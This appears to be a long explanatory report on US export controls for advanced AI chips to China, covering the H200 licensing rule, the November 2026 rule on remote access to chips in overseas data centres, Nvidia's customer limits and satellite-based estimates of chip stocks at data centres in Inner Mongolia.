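### What the chip is for

China's armed forces, national police and intelligence services count as military end users. So does any company whose activities are meant to support military uses, which could include a commercial cloud provider with an army contract.

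The rule on supercomputers is easier to break by accident. The regulations define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). An exporter who knows that chips are for such a machine in China needs a licence, even for some chips too slow to fall under 3A090. An H20 performs about 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them reach 200 petaflops. They would fit in a hall 20 metres square with a three-metre ceiling.

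That is a small installation by the standards of Inner Mongolia. BIS recognised this problem in 2023, when it asked for comments on whether ordinary commercial data centres would increasingly meet the definition. An H20 whose performance did not trigger a licence requirement might still have needed a licence because of the thousands of others in the same room.

BIS also warned in May 2025 that supplying chips to cloud providers can require a licence if the chips will help train AI models for companies headquartered in China. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes this policy as an application of the EAR's "catch-all" controls, which depend on what the user does rather than on the item's classification.

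### Knowledge, red flags and resale

BIS can fine an exporter who sends an H100 to China without a licence even if the exporter made an honest mistake. But many rules about owners and uses, including the 2023 headquarters test, apply only to someone with "knowledge".

In the EAR, knowledge includes "awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. BIS can infer that awareness when someone consciously disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning more. A dealer who suspects that a new Malaysian customer belongs to a Chinese group and decides not to ask has knowledge in this sense.

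A red flag is a warning sign that a seller must resolve before going ahead. BIS added five to its guidance in 2023. One applies when the customer's stated purpose does not match the product's normal use. Another concerns chip factories that receive orders from Chinese companies or from certain countries. If the design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory beside the processor), the factory should assume the chip probably needs a licence. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors.

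This flag starts from the chip's design, which a factory can examine even if a shell company misrepresents who is behind the order. BIS has since required factories to presume that many advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule left factories fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its ultimate parent is in certain countries.

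General Prohibition 10 of the EAR extends liability beyond the first unlawful sale to anyone who later deals with the chip knowing of the violation. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the rule's list of forbidden acts, which includes "finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use". A broker, a bank, a data-centre landlord and a repair company can each break the law over the same smuggled server if each knows enough about how it got there, but a buyer who had no reason to suspect a violation does not.

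In November 2026, BIS applied similar reasoning to changes of use. If a data centre outside China starts renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies after its chips arrive, the party making that change needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original purchase.

### The January 2026 rule for the H200

On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chips must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule appeared.

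| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Case-by-case review for China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau qualify for case-by-case review. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence for chips shipped to China directly from Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring Taiwanese-made H200s to the United States first. The same presumption still applies to in-country transfers and to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company can therefore get a case-by-case review for H200s in Inner Mongolia, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial for the same chips. BIS gave no reason in the rule for treating them differently.

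The exporter must make nine certifications, several of which protect American buyers. Sales to China must not delay US orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for US users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received since its launch, measured by computing power. If US customers had received a million H200s, the total for China and Macau could be no more than 500,000.

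Other conditions concern the users:

- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, or chemical or biological weapons purposes, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List or subject to certain weapons-related sanctions.
- The recipient must have procedures for checking its customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips over a network. The exporter passes a description of these to BIS.
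- The exporter must list every intended cloud customer that is in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there.
- If the recipient rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers may give barred parties remote access to an algorithm trained on them, or transfer the resulting model weights to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
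- The exporter must describe the physical security at the recipient's site.

Many Chinese AI companies publish their model weights for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition on model weights would stop a cloud customer from doing this with a model trained on licensed H200s.

An independent laboratory must also test each shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It checks processing performance, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of links to other chips. It may test a sample that it selects rather than every chip. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, for any reason.

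This test is strong evidence of what leaves the United States, but not of what happens later. Checking the conditions on customers, weights and site security depends largely on information from the Chinese recipient. BIS promises to check the certifications "using any methods it deems appropriate", but its officers still need Beijing's permission to visit. None of the nine certifications requires technology that would report a chip's location after delivery, although BIS could require such technology in an individual licence.

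As long as BIS keeps the affiliates rule suspended, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed group does not automatically fail the condition on listed parties. Officials can still take the parent into account and refuse.

The November 2026 rule is the largest later change to the chip controls. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of what it changed mentions a change to the H200 policy.

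### Exceptions and validated end users

In 2023 BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which lets sellers export certain chips to China without an individual licence, though they must notify the agency first. The exception does not cover data-centre chips in the upper tier, 3A090.a, which includes the H100 and H200.

BIS can also approve a company in advance as a "validated end user", which lets suppliers send it specified items without applying for a licence each time. In 2023, companies in China with this status included a subsidiary of the American chip designer AMD and the chipmaker Shanghai Huahong Grace. BIS reworded both approvals in that year's chip rule so that they would not cover AI hardware.

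In October 2024 BIS opened a version of the scheme for data centres. An operator had to disclose its owners and customers, show how it protected its buildings and networks, accept inspections and file regular reports. In exchange, it could receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. Sites in Country Group D:5 could not join, which excluded any data centre in Ulanqab.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, split the scheme in two. One version allowed companies from the United States and close allies to build in many countries, and the other approved companies for a single country and capped their computing power.

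Under the data-centre scheme, the operator lets American officials inspect the site and in return gets chips with less paperwork. This arrangement is hard to reproduce in China. The H200 rule requires similar information about security and customers but does not guarantee inspections.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security's May 2025 warning about Huawei's chips rests on General Prohibition 10. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), the bureau wrote that advanced Chinese AI chips were "likely developed or produced in violation of U.S. export controls".

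BIS named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* stresses that the list is not exhaustive and that BIS presumes a violation for any chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds and comes from a company headquartered in China. The Ascend 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. The newer 950 series, which DeepSeek reportedly plans to install in Inner Mongolia, is not on the list but exceeds the threshold, with a TPP of about 8,000 by Huawei's published figures.

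The guidance also makes it harder to claim ignorance. The law firm Freshfields compares it to an "is informed" letter addressed to the whole industry, because BIS has told everyone that there is a high probability of a violation. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, also reads it as notice to companies inside and outside the United States.

BIS presumes that Ascend chips came from unlicensed transactions, but it has not shown publicly that every one did. A user could in principle rebut the presumption with evidence that the chip's designer and manufacturer had the permissions they needed. Few users are likely to have such evidence, because Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019.

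### Five cases

The table applies the test to five chips, assuming that no listed party or military user is involved unless the case involves Huawei.

| Chip and place | What decides the case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| H800 in Ulanqab, exported before the 2023 ban | The date of export | The owner may keep and use it. Selling it to another company now requires a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse. |
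| H200 in Ulanqab, exported under a licence | The terms of the licence | Lawful while the approved recipient and its customers keep to the terms. A sale to a new owner needs another licence, again with a presumption of denial. |
| Blackwell B200 in Ulanqab | The chip's performance and its location | Unlawful without a licence. The chip exceeds both limits in the H200 rule, so BIS presumes denial. |
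| Blackwell B200 in Malaysia, owned by a Chinese subsidiary | The parent's headquarters | Unlawful to export there without a licence, with a presumption of denial. Under the May 2026 guidance, a bona fide operator may not have to switch it off. |
| Huawei Ascend 910C in Ulanqab | How Huawei had it designed and made | BIS presumes an earlier violation, so knowingly buying, financing or using the chip risks another one. |

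The 2023 ban took effect for exporters in general on 17 November, but in October the US government had already told Nvidia to stop selling the H800. Blackwell chips reached the market only after the headquarters test was in force, so the Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia could not have bought them under the older rules.

The model and location of a B200 in Ulanqab are nearly enough to show that it is there unlawfully, since a licence is improbable. For a B200 in Malaysia, an investigator would also have to trace the owner's parent company. For an H800, the investigator would need a dated invoice and a record of any later sale, because a chip that was unlawfully resold last year looks the same as one still with its first owner.

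## Chinese companies renting chips that stand abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not lawfully install Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Ulanqab could rent them in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in January 2009 that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not apply to providing computing power over a network. It reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

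A company exports a chip by sending it abroad, and exports software by sending the code or letting someone abroad download it. A customer in Beijing who rents a server in Malaysia sends data and gets results back, but the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS similarly let foreigners use software on American servers remotely, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

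BIS wrote the first opinion thirteen years before it controlled AI chips. The gap became more useful to Chinese companies in November 2023, when the headquarters test stopped them from buying H100s without a licence, even for a data centre in Singapore. A Singaporean company could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

Southern Malaysia is about 4,500 kilometres from Beijing, so a signal takes at least 22 milliseconds each way, roughly ten times the delay to Ulanqab. The delay hardly matters for a training job that runs for weeks.

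### The boom in Southeast Asia

Chinese demand has driven much of Southeast Asia's data-centre construction, particularly in Malaysia and Indonesia, where investors have put billions of dollars into AI infrastructure. In the usual arrangement, a cloud company buys servers full of Nvidia chips and leases computing time on them to customers, including Chinese ones, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026), which draws on Financial Times reporting. China's leading AI developers still rely heavily on Nvidia for their flagship models, above all in early-stage training, which needs the most computing.

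Nvidia's Singapore subsidiary booked $104 billion of revenue in 2025, up 72% from about $60 billion a year earlier. That figure overstates sales to Southeast Asia, because the subsidiary also books some of Nvidia's revenue from Taiwan and China. The growth is still striking for a region with few large AI developers of its own.

The US government had been considering limits on China's use of chips abroad for some time. In August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that restrictions could cover remote use as well as chip shipments, which would create more compliance work for Southeast Asian operators.

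### What the November 2026 rule requires

The interim final rule that BIS published on 19 November 2026 adds section 744.24 to the EAR. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows that the data centre will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of computing. The same applies to customers from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents.

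BIS regulates the shipment of a chip according to how someone will use it, but did not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Wiley therefore finds that the rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. A chip that an American company installs in Virginia never leaves the country, so the new section does not appear to stop a Chinese customer from renting it. A bill by Representative Michael Lawler would extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives has passed it, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

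The licence requirement begins when Chinese customers' access exceeds 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined total processing performance of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese customers in Singapore and another 400 in Malaysia, neither site reaches 12 million TPP, but together they come to 12.6 million, which exceeds the limit if the sites are linked.

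The same headquarters test that applies to buyers determines whether a customer counts as Chinese. Access can be direct or indirect, so renting through a reseller makes no legal difference.

A later change of customers can also trigger the requirement. A data centre in Japan might buy 2,000 H100s for Japanese universities, lose the contract and offer the chips to Tencent. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats the new use as an in-country transfer, even though the servers have not moved.

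Exporters cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with a small share of American content, so covered American chips remain under the rule even after a foreign manufacturer builds them into a server.

One broad exemption covers "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose products in online shops or videos on social media, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, could rent thousands of chips abroad to select videos without triggering the new requirement, but not to train a chatbot. The same servers can do both jobs, so an operator that relies on the exemption needs to know who its tenant is and what the tenant is running.

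BIS will review applications case by case, so a Malaysian operator that wants to rent 2,000 H100s to Tencent has a better chance of a licence than Tencent's own Malaysian subsidiary, which faces a presumption of denial. This may be because renting leaves a non-Chinese company in control of the hardware and able to cut off the tenant.

Data centres that were already above the threshold when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This penalty affects their supply of new chips, so it is a serious threat to operators that are expanding but a weaker one to those that have all the chips they need. A separate clause gives some shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

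### How much computing the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to roughly 760 chips. This conversion matches one for the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which set a national quota of 790 million TPP. The law firm Perkins Coie equated that quota to about 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP each.

For a Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, the threshold is about 333 chips. Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72, so five racks would exceed it. Because BIS set the threshold in TPP, the number of chips needed to reach it will fall with each faster generation.

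Either number is tiny compared with a frontier training cluster. In 2024 the American company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 H100s, more than 130 times the threshold. DeepSeek reportedly plans a cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, which would be about 100 times the threshold.

A cluster at the threshold is still useful. At full speed, 760 H100s would complete 10<sup>25</sup> operations, roughly the size of the largest training runs of 2023, in about five months. Real training runs often achieve around 40% of full speed, so this would probably take a little over a year. The same chips could also run finished models for customers or test ideas for a larger training run elsewhere. BIS says it aims to cover computing that can train or run advanced models, and a threshold of 760 chips makes more sense for running them than for training the largest ones.

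The Diffusion Rule was less strict about quantities of this size. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* describes its exception for small orders that did not "present significant national security risks". The exception allowed a single recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. That was more than twice the amount that BIS now considers significant when the user is Chinese, although the comparison is imperfect because the exception limited annual purchases and the new threshold limits how much computing Chinese customers can use at one time.

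BIS's introduction to the rule also leaves unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them together. One passage refers to "companies" and another to "an entity". A data centre with ten unrelated Chinese tenants using 100 H100s each would need a licence only if the tenants are counted together. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up computing.

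### Licences for five countries

The rule's other main part requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The reports that come with the exemption for American-owned companies are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

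The exemption covers only the five-country requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia still needs a licence if it intends to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. The table shows how the two parts combine with the older headquarters test, assuming that no recommender system, listed party or military user is involved.

| New chips and owner | Customers | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
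| 300 B200s in Japan, Japanese owner | All Chinese | No: 10.8 million TPP is below the threshold |
| 400 B200s in Japan, Japanese owner | All Chinese | Yes: 14.4 million TPP is above it |
| 400 B200s in Malaysia, Malaysian owner | None Chinese | Yes, because of the country |
| 400 B200s in Malaysia, American owner | None Chinese | No, but the exporter must file reports |
| 400 B200s in Malaysia, American owner | All Chinese | Yes, because of the customers |
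| 8 B200s in Japan, Chinese owner | Any | Yes, because of the owner's headquarters |

### Nvidia's own limits

Nvidia had begun to restrict the business before the rule appeared. On 3 November the Financial Times reported that the company was telling cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, Nvidia's sales staff and regional teams gave the instruction verbally, and it applied only to new contracts. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, gives the 51% as a share of revenue. The share of revenue could differ from the share of services if Chinese customers pay more than others for the same computing. Nvidia would neither confirm nor deny the report.

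Nvidia's percentage limit and BIS's fixed threshold can give opposite results. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit, even though that is more than sixty times BIS's threshold. A small provider that rented all of its 500 H100s to Chinese companies would break Nvidia's limit but stay below BIS's threshold.

After the rule took effect, Nvidia went further and told manufacturers to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026), an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle. TechSpot reports that Dell and Supermicro, which build servers around Nvidia's chips, told customers that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Brazil, the fifth country, was not on the reported list.

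Nvidia declined to comment. The Financial Times' sources said Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply, and could not say whether the halt was temporary. If they are right, the halt is better evidence of uncertainty about compliance than of how much trade BIS will eventually allow, since the rule lets exporters apply for licences.

The effects reached lenders within days. Aolani, a cloud company in Singapore, had planned to lease advanced computing to ByteDance. Two people told the Financial Times that some of the project's bankers had stopped issuing credit worth about $500 million.

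### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies remotely. Morrison Foerster call these claims "significant but contestable". Whether the claims are correct matters to exporters as well as operators, because an old sale made without a required licence could still bring a penalty.

Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they could reasonably have relied on when they signed their contracts. BIS, however, calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", meaning the headquarters test, and can point to its May 2025 warning about chips that cloud providers use to train models for Chinese companies.

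The two positions conflict most clearly when one customer rents all of an operator's chips. For example, a Malaysian company might buy 5,000 chips after agreeing to lease them all to one Chinese company for the chips' whole working life. The old opinions cover the computing service, but they do not settle whether the original exporter was really supplying the Chinese company. An operator that rents chips by the hour to hundreds of customers has a much stronger case that it was the end user.

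The reprieve in BIS's May 2026 guidance gives existing operators some protection. The law firm Hogan Lovells reads it as covering even chips that data centres may have received without a valid licence. But the guidance does not define the "bona fide" operators it protects, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out. Greenberg Traurig thinks its reference to voluntary disclosure may signal closer scrutiny of past sales. An operator that reports a doubtful purchase might reduce its penalty, but it would also give BIS evidence about a transaction that may have been legal.

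### Who wrote the rule

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

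The announcement followed a public dispute. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for suspected diversion. President Trump acknowledged the tension between the departments and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024.

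The rule's unusual authorship probably makes little difference to its legal force, because BIS issued it as an amendment to its own regulations, but it may matter more for the rule's quality. BIS's licensing staff have to apply terms that other officials drafted, and operators say they lack instructions. "No one knows how to apply for this license", an executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times.

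### Finding out who the tenant is

The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and exporters to conduct "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership. Ownership is obvious for a tenant such as Alibaba, but when the tenant is a small Singapore company owned by a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, the data-centre operator may know only what the tenant chooses to disclose.

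The law firm Parker Poe (2026) describes similar problems with the suspended affiliates rule. No screening product on the market could add up listed parties' stakes as that rule requires, and European privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law might prohibit a company from obtaining the data. The headquarters test is simpler in one respect, since the operator needs to identify only the company at the top, but the same laws may prevent the operator from doing so.

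The knowledge standard limits the burden because section 744.24 does not cover someone who makes reasonable checks but honestly fails to discover the Chinese use.

The size of the threshold also helps. At two dollars per chip-hour, a tenant using 760 H100s around the clock would pay more than $13 million a year. An operator can afford to investigate a customer of that size and has commercial reasons to do so. A reseller with hundreds of small customers, any of which might belong to the same Chinese group, is much harder to check. Audits of rented capacity could help, but they would still rely mainly on the operator's own records.

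Operators in Southeast Asia now need customer information comparable to the lists that the Bureau of Industry and Security already requires for H200 licences, even for customers they may have served for years.

### Objections from industry, host countries and Beijing

Cloud providers complained about lost sales even before the rule appeared. Udinmwen reported one reaction, that Nvidia's limits "will definitely hurt business". Nvidia argues more broadly that America cannot win the AI race unless its AI infrastructure "wins worldwide". If American chips become hard to rent, Chinese developers will have more reason to improve their software for Huawei's chips, and other customers may follow.

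BIS argues that remote use should not be a way around controls on physical shipments. Its position is hard to fault on consistency, because training the same model on the same chips gives a Chinese company much the same result in Malaysia as in Ulanqab. Nvidia's warning concerns the longer term. A rented chip earns money for an American supplier and stays where a non-Chinese operator can switch it off, whereas Washington has no such control over a Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia. How much the rule pushes developers towards Huawei depends on whether Huawei can make enough chips to replace those they lose.

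Host countries stand to lose investment, and the exemption for American companies puts local cloud providers at a disadvantage. The Trump administration accepted a similar complaint in 2025, when it cited other countries' resentment at being treated as second-tier as one reason for abandoning the Diffusion Rule.

BIS justifies treating the five countries differently by citing a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The new requirement is also narrower than the Diffusion Rule's worldwide one. Even so, an honest Malaysian provider with no Chinese customers needs a licence because of what other companies in its country may have done. BIS has also put pressure on the governments. It will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls.

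China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Asked earlier about Nvidia's limits, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had called for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country.

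The United States replies that its controls apply to American technology wherever it goes. A data centre in Malaysia can serve any Chinese customer with chips that fall outside the EAR, though few advanced chips do. Beijing's appeal to non-discrimination is also awkward, because about a year earlier it had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. China can answer that it was regulating its own public spending, while Washington is regulating a contract between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one.

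The rule is in force while BIS collects comments on it. The comment period closes on 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing data centres must have their licences, so operators will probably have to apply before they learn whether BIS intends to change the threshold.

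## Working out from outside what chips an inland cluster holds

To judge whether a chip in Ulanqab is lawful, an investigator needs to know its model as well as its location. Outsiders cannot inspect the chips inside a Chinese data hall, but they can use overhead images of the buildings to estimate how much power the cooling equipment could support, and then how much computing that power could run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the most detailed public version of this approach, which the group has applied to several sites in Inner Mongolia.

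### Finding a site and dating its buildings

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, databases and social media. If its researchers know only the city or county, they search free satellite images for large areas of cleared land. They then buy commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which are sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

From above, a large data centre looks like a warehouse except for its cooling and power equipment. Cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof, backup generators stand in rows along the walls, and a substation connects the site to the grid. Chinese substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, so analysts look for the cables coming out of them.

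Data centres in Ulanqab are easy to find because the companies and the city advertise them. Elsewhere, many sites go unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. It estimates that sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* uses a series of images to date the construction of Bayin, VNET's campus in Ulanqab. Builders began clearing the land in March 2024. By February 2025 five buildings were going up, with chillers (machines that remove heat from the cooling system) in place but no finished roofs. Building 1 was structurally complete in April 2025. Epoch AI allowed three months for fitting it out and counted it as operational from July. It counted four buildings as operational by December.

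The opening dates are inferences because satellite images don't show servers being switched on, and they show little except vehicles once construction ends. The latest high-resolution image of the campus dates from May 2026, so any changes described after that are projections.

Satellite images are still a good check on what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with the builder's announcement for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image taken on 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

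### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity limits how many chips can run there. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from visible features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

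IT power is the power that the computers and their network draw. An estimate of it based on cooling capacity has to be scaled down, because the cooling system also removes heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by the site's peak power usage effectiveness gives the power of the whole facility.

At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

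Such close agreement is unusual. Epoch AI gives several measures of its error:

- In theory the true cooling capacity could be up to twice the estimate, or as little as half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.
- In the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were nearly perfect.
- Where they had some other reference, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that value.
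- Further analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

The last figure is the safest to use for a new site because the researchers adjusted the model to fit the reference cases. Mistaking the type of equipment can cause a much larger error. When they treated the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin as evaporative cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

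Epoch AI estimates that the Bayin campus has 221 megawatts of IT capacity. A factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of about 160 to 310 megawatts. Ulanqab's climate adds some doubt, since a chiller can shed more heat into cold air than into warm air. The estimate also doesn't show how much of the capacity is in use, and a hall with cooling for 50 megawatts may be half empty.

### From megawatts to computing speed

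Researchers state the computing speed of a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same speed. Epoch AI uses each chip's maximum speed on 8-bit numbers, which is 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for the H100. The conversion takes two steps:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

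H100e = number of chips × speed per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>)

Both steps depend on the model of chip. Epoch AI thinks the Bayin campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and estimates that it has the computing power of 123,000 Nvidia H100s. At the 910C's published speed, that is about 156,000 chips drawing 1.42 kilowatts each.

Huawei's CloudMatrix system allows a rough check of Epoch AI's figure. It draws nearly 600 kilowatts for 384 of these chips, or about 1.56 kilowatts each. At that rate, 221 megawatts would run 141,000 chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, which is roughly 10% below Epoch AI's figure.

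The same 221 megawatts gives quite different results for Nvidia chips. By Nvidia's specifications, a server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and one with eight B200s about 14.3 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 14% for networking and other computing equipment, which gives 1.45 kilowatts per H100 and 2.04 per B200. For the H20, the table multiplies the chip's rated 400 watts by 1.74, Epoch AI's general allowance for servers without detailed specifications.

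| Chip | Power per chip, with overhead | Chips on 221 MW | Computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.70 kW | 318,000 | 47,000 H100e |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.42 kW | 156,000 | 123,000 H100e |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 1.45 kW | 152,000 | 152,000 H100e |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.04 kW | 108,000 | 247,000 H100e |

The same buildings, with the same chillers, could hold anywhere from 47,000 to 247,000 H100e. This more than fivefold range is much wider than the usual error in the power estimate.

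The B200 is about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. It also draws more power, so on the same power supply, a building full of B200s would have about twice the computing speed of one full of 910Cs.

Even an exact figure for a site's computing speed would not show whether its chips were lawful. The H100 and H200 have the same speed and rated power, but an H200 in Ulanqab may well have a licence, while an H100 there probably does not.

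A second site in Inner Mongolia shows how the assumed chip affects published estimates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre near Hohhot has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100e, assuming a mix of 910C chips and older 910Bs. That is about 480 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 560 at Bayin.

### Evidence for the make of chip

Images cannot show which chips a data centre holds, so Epoch AI usually infers this from estimates of which companies own which chips, assuming that chips reach a data centre about three months after sale. This works fairly well for Google, which mostly installs its own processors, but less well for a landlord like VNET, whose tenants may bring their own servers.

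Epoch AI names ByteDance as the possible owner and user of the chips at Bayin, but labels both attributions "speculative". VNET has described the campus as oriented towards large language models and able to handle training, so it probably holds accelerators, but the description does not show which ones. ByteDance, or any other Chinese tenant, could have filled the first building with H20s bought before the United States began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

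Inferring a site's chips from normal supply has a serious weakness for enforcement. If a tenant had installed smuggled B200s in building 2, the usual sales estimates would probably leave them out, and the researchers would still assume Huawei chips. The estimate of 123,000 H100e is reasonable for judging China's total computing power, but it is not evidence that the campus is free of restricted chips. The $8.4 billion cost estimate is not evidence of this either, because Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt whatever the hardware.

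Documents can be more specific. In the United States, air-quality permits list a site's backup generators, and construction permits sometimes include blueprints. Countries vary widely in what they publish. Chinese project approvals and tenders sometimes give the number and model of servers that a buyer wants. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) used procurement records to link restricted buyers to Nvidia hardware. Tenders are good evidence of what buyers wanted but weaker evidence of what suppliers delivered.

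Seeing the equipment itself is better evidence still. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* identified a GB300 NVL72 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products, at a data centre in the Yangtze River Delta. Huang is a former employee of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. One such rack draws roughly 150 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a satellite image.

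The cooling estimate is most useful for ruling out large claims. Running 100,000 H100s takes about 145 megawatts of IT power. If a company claims to run that many at a site with cooling for 20 megawatts, the claim is false even if the documents support it.

### The approvals in Xinjiang and Qinghai

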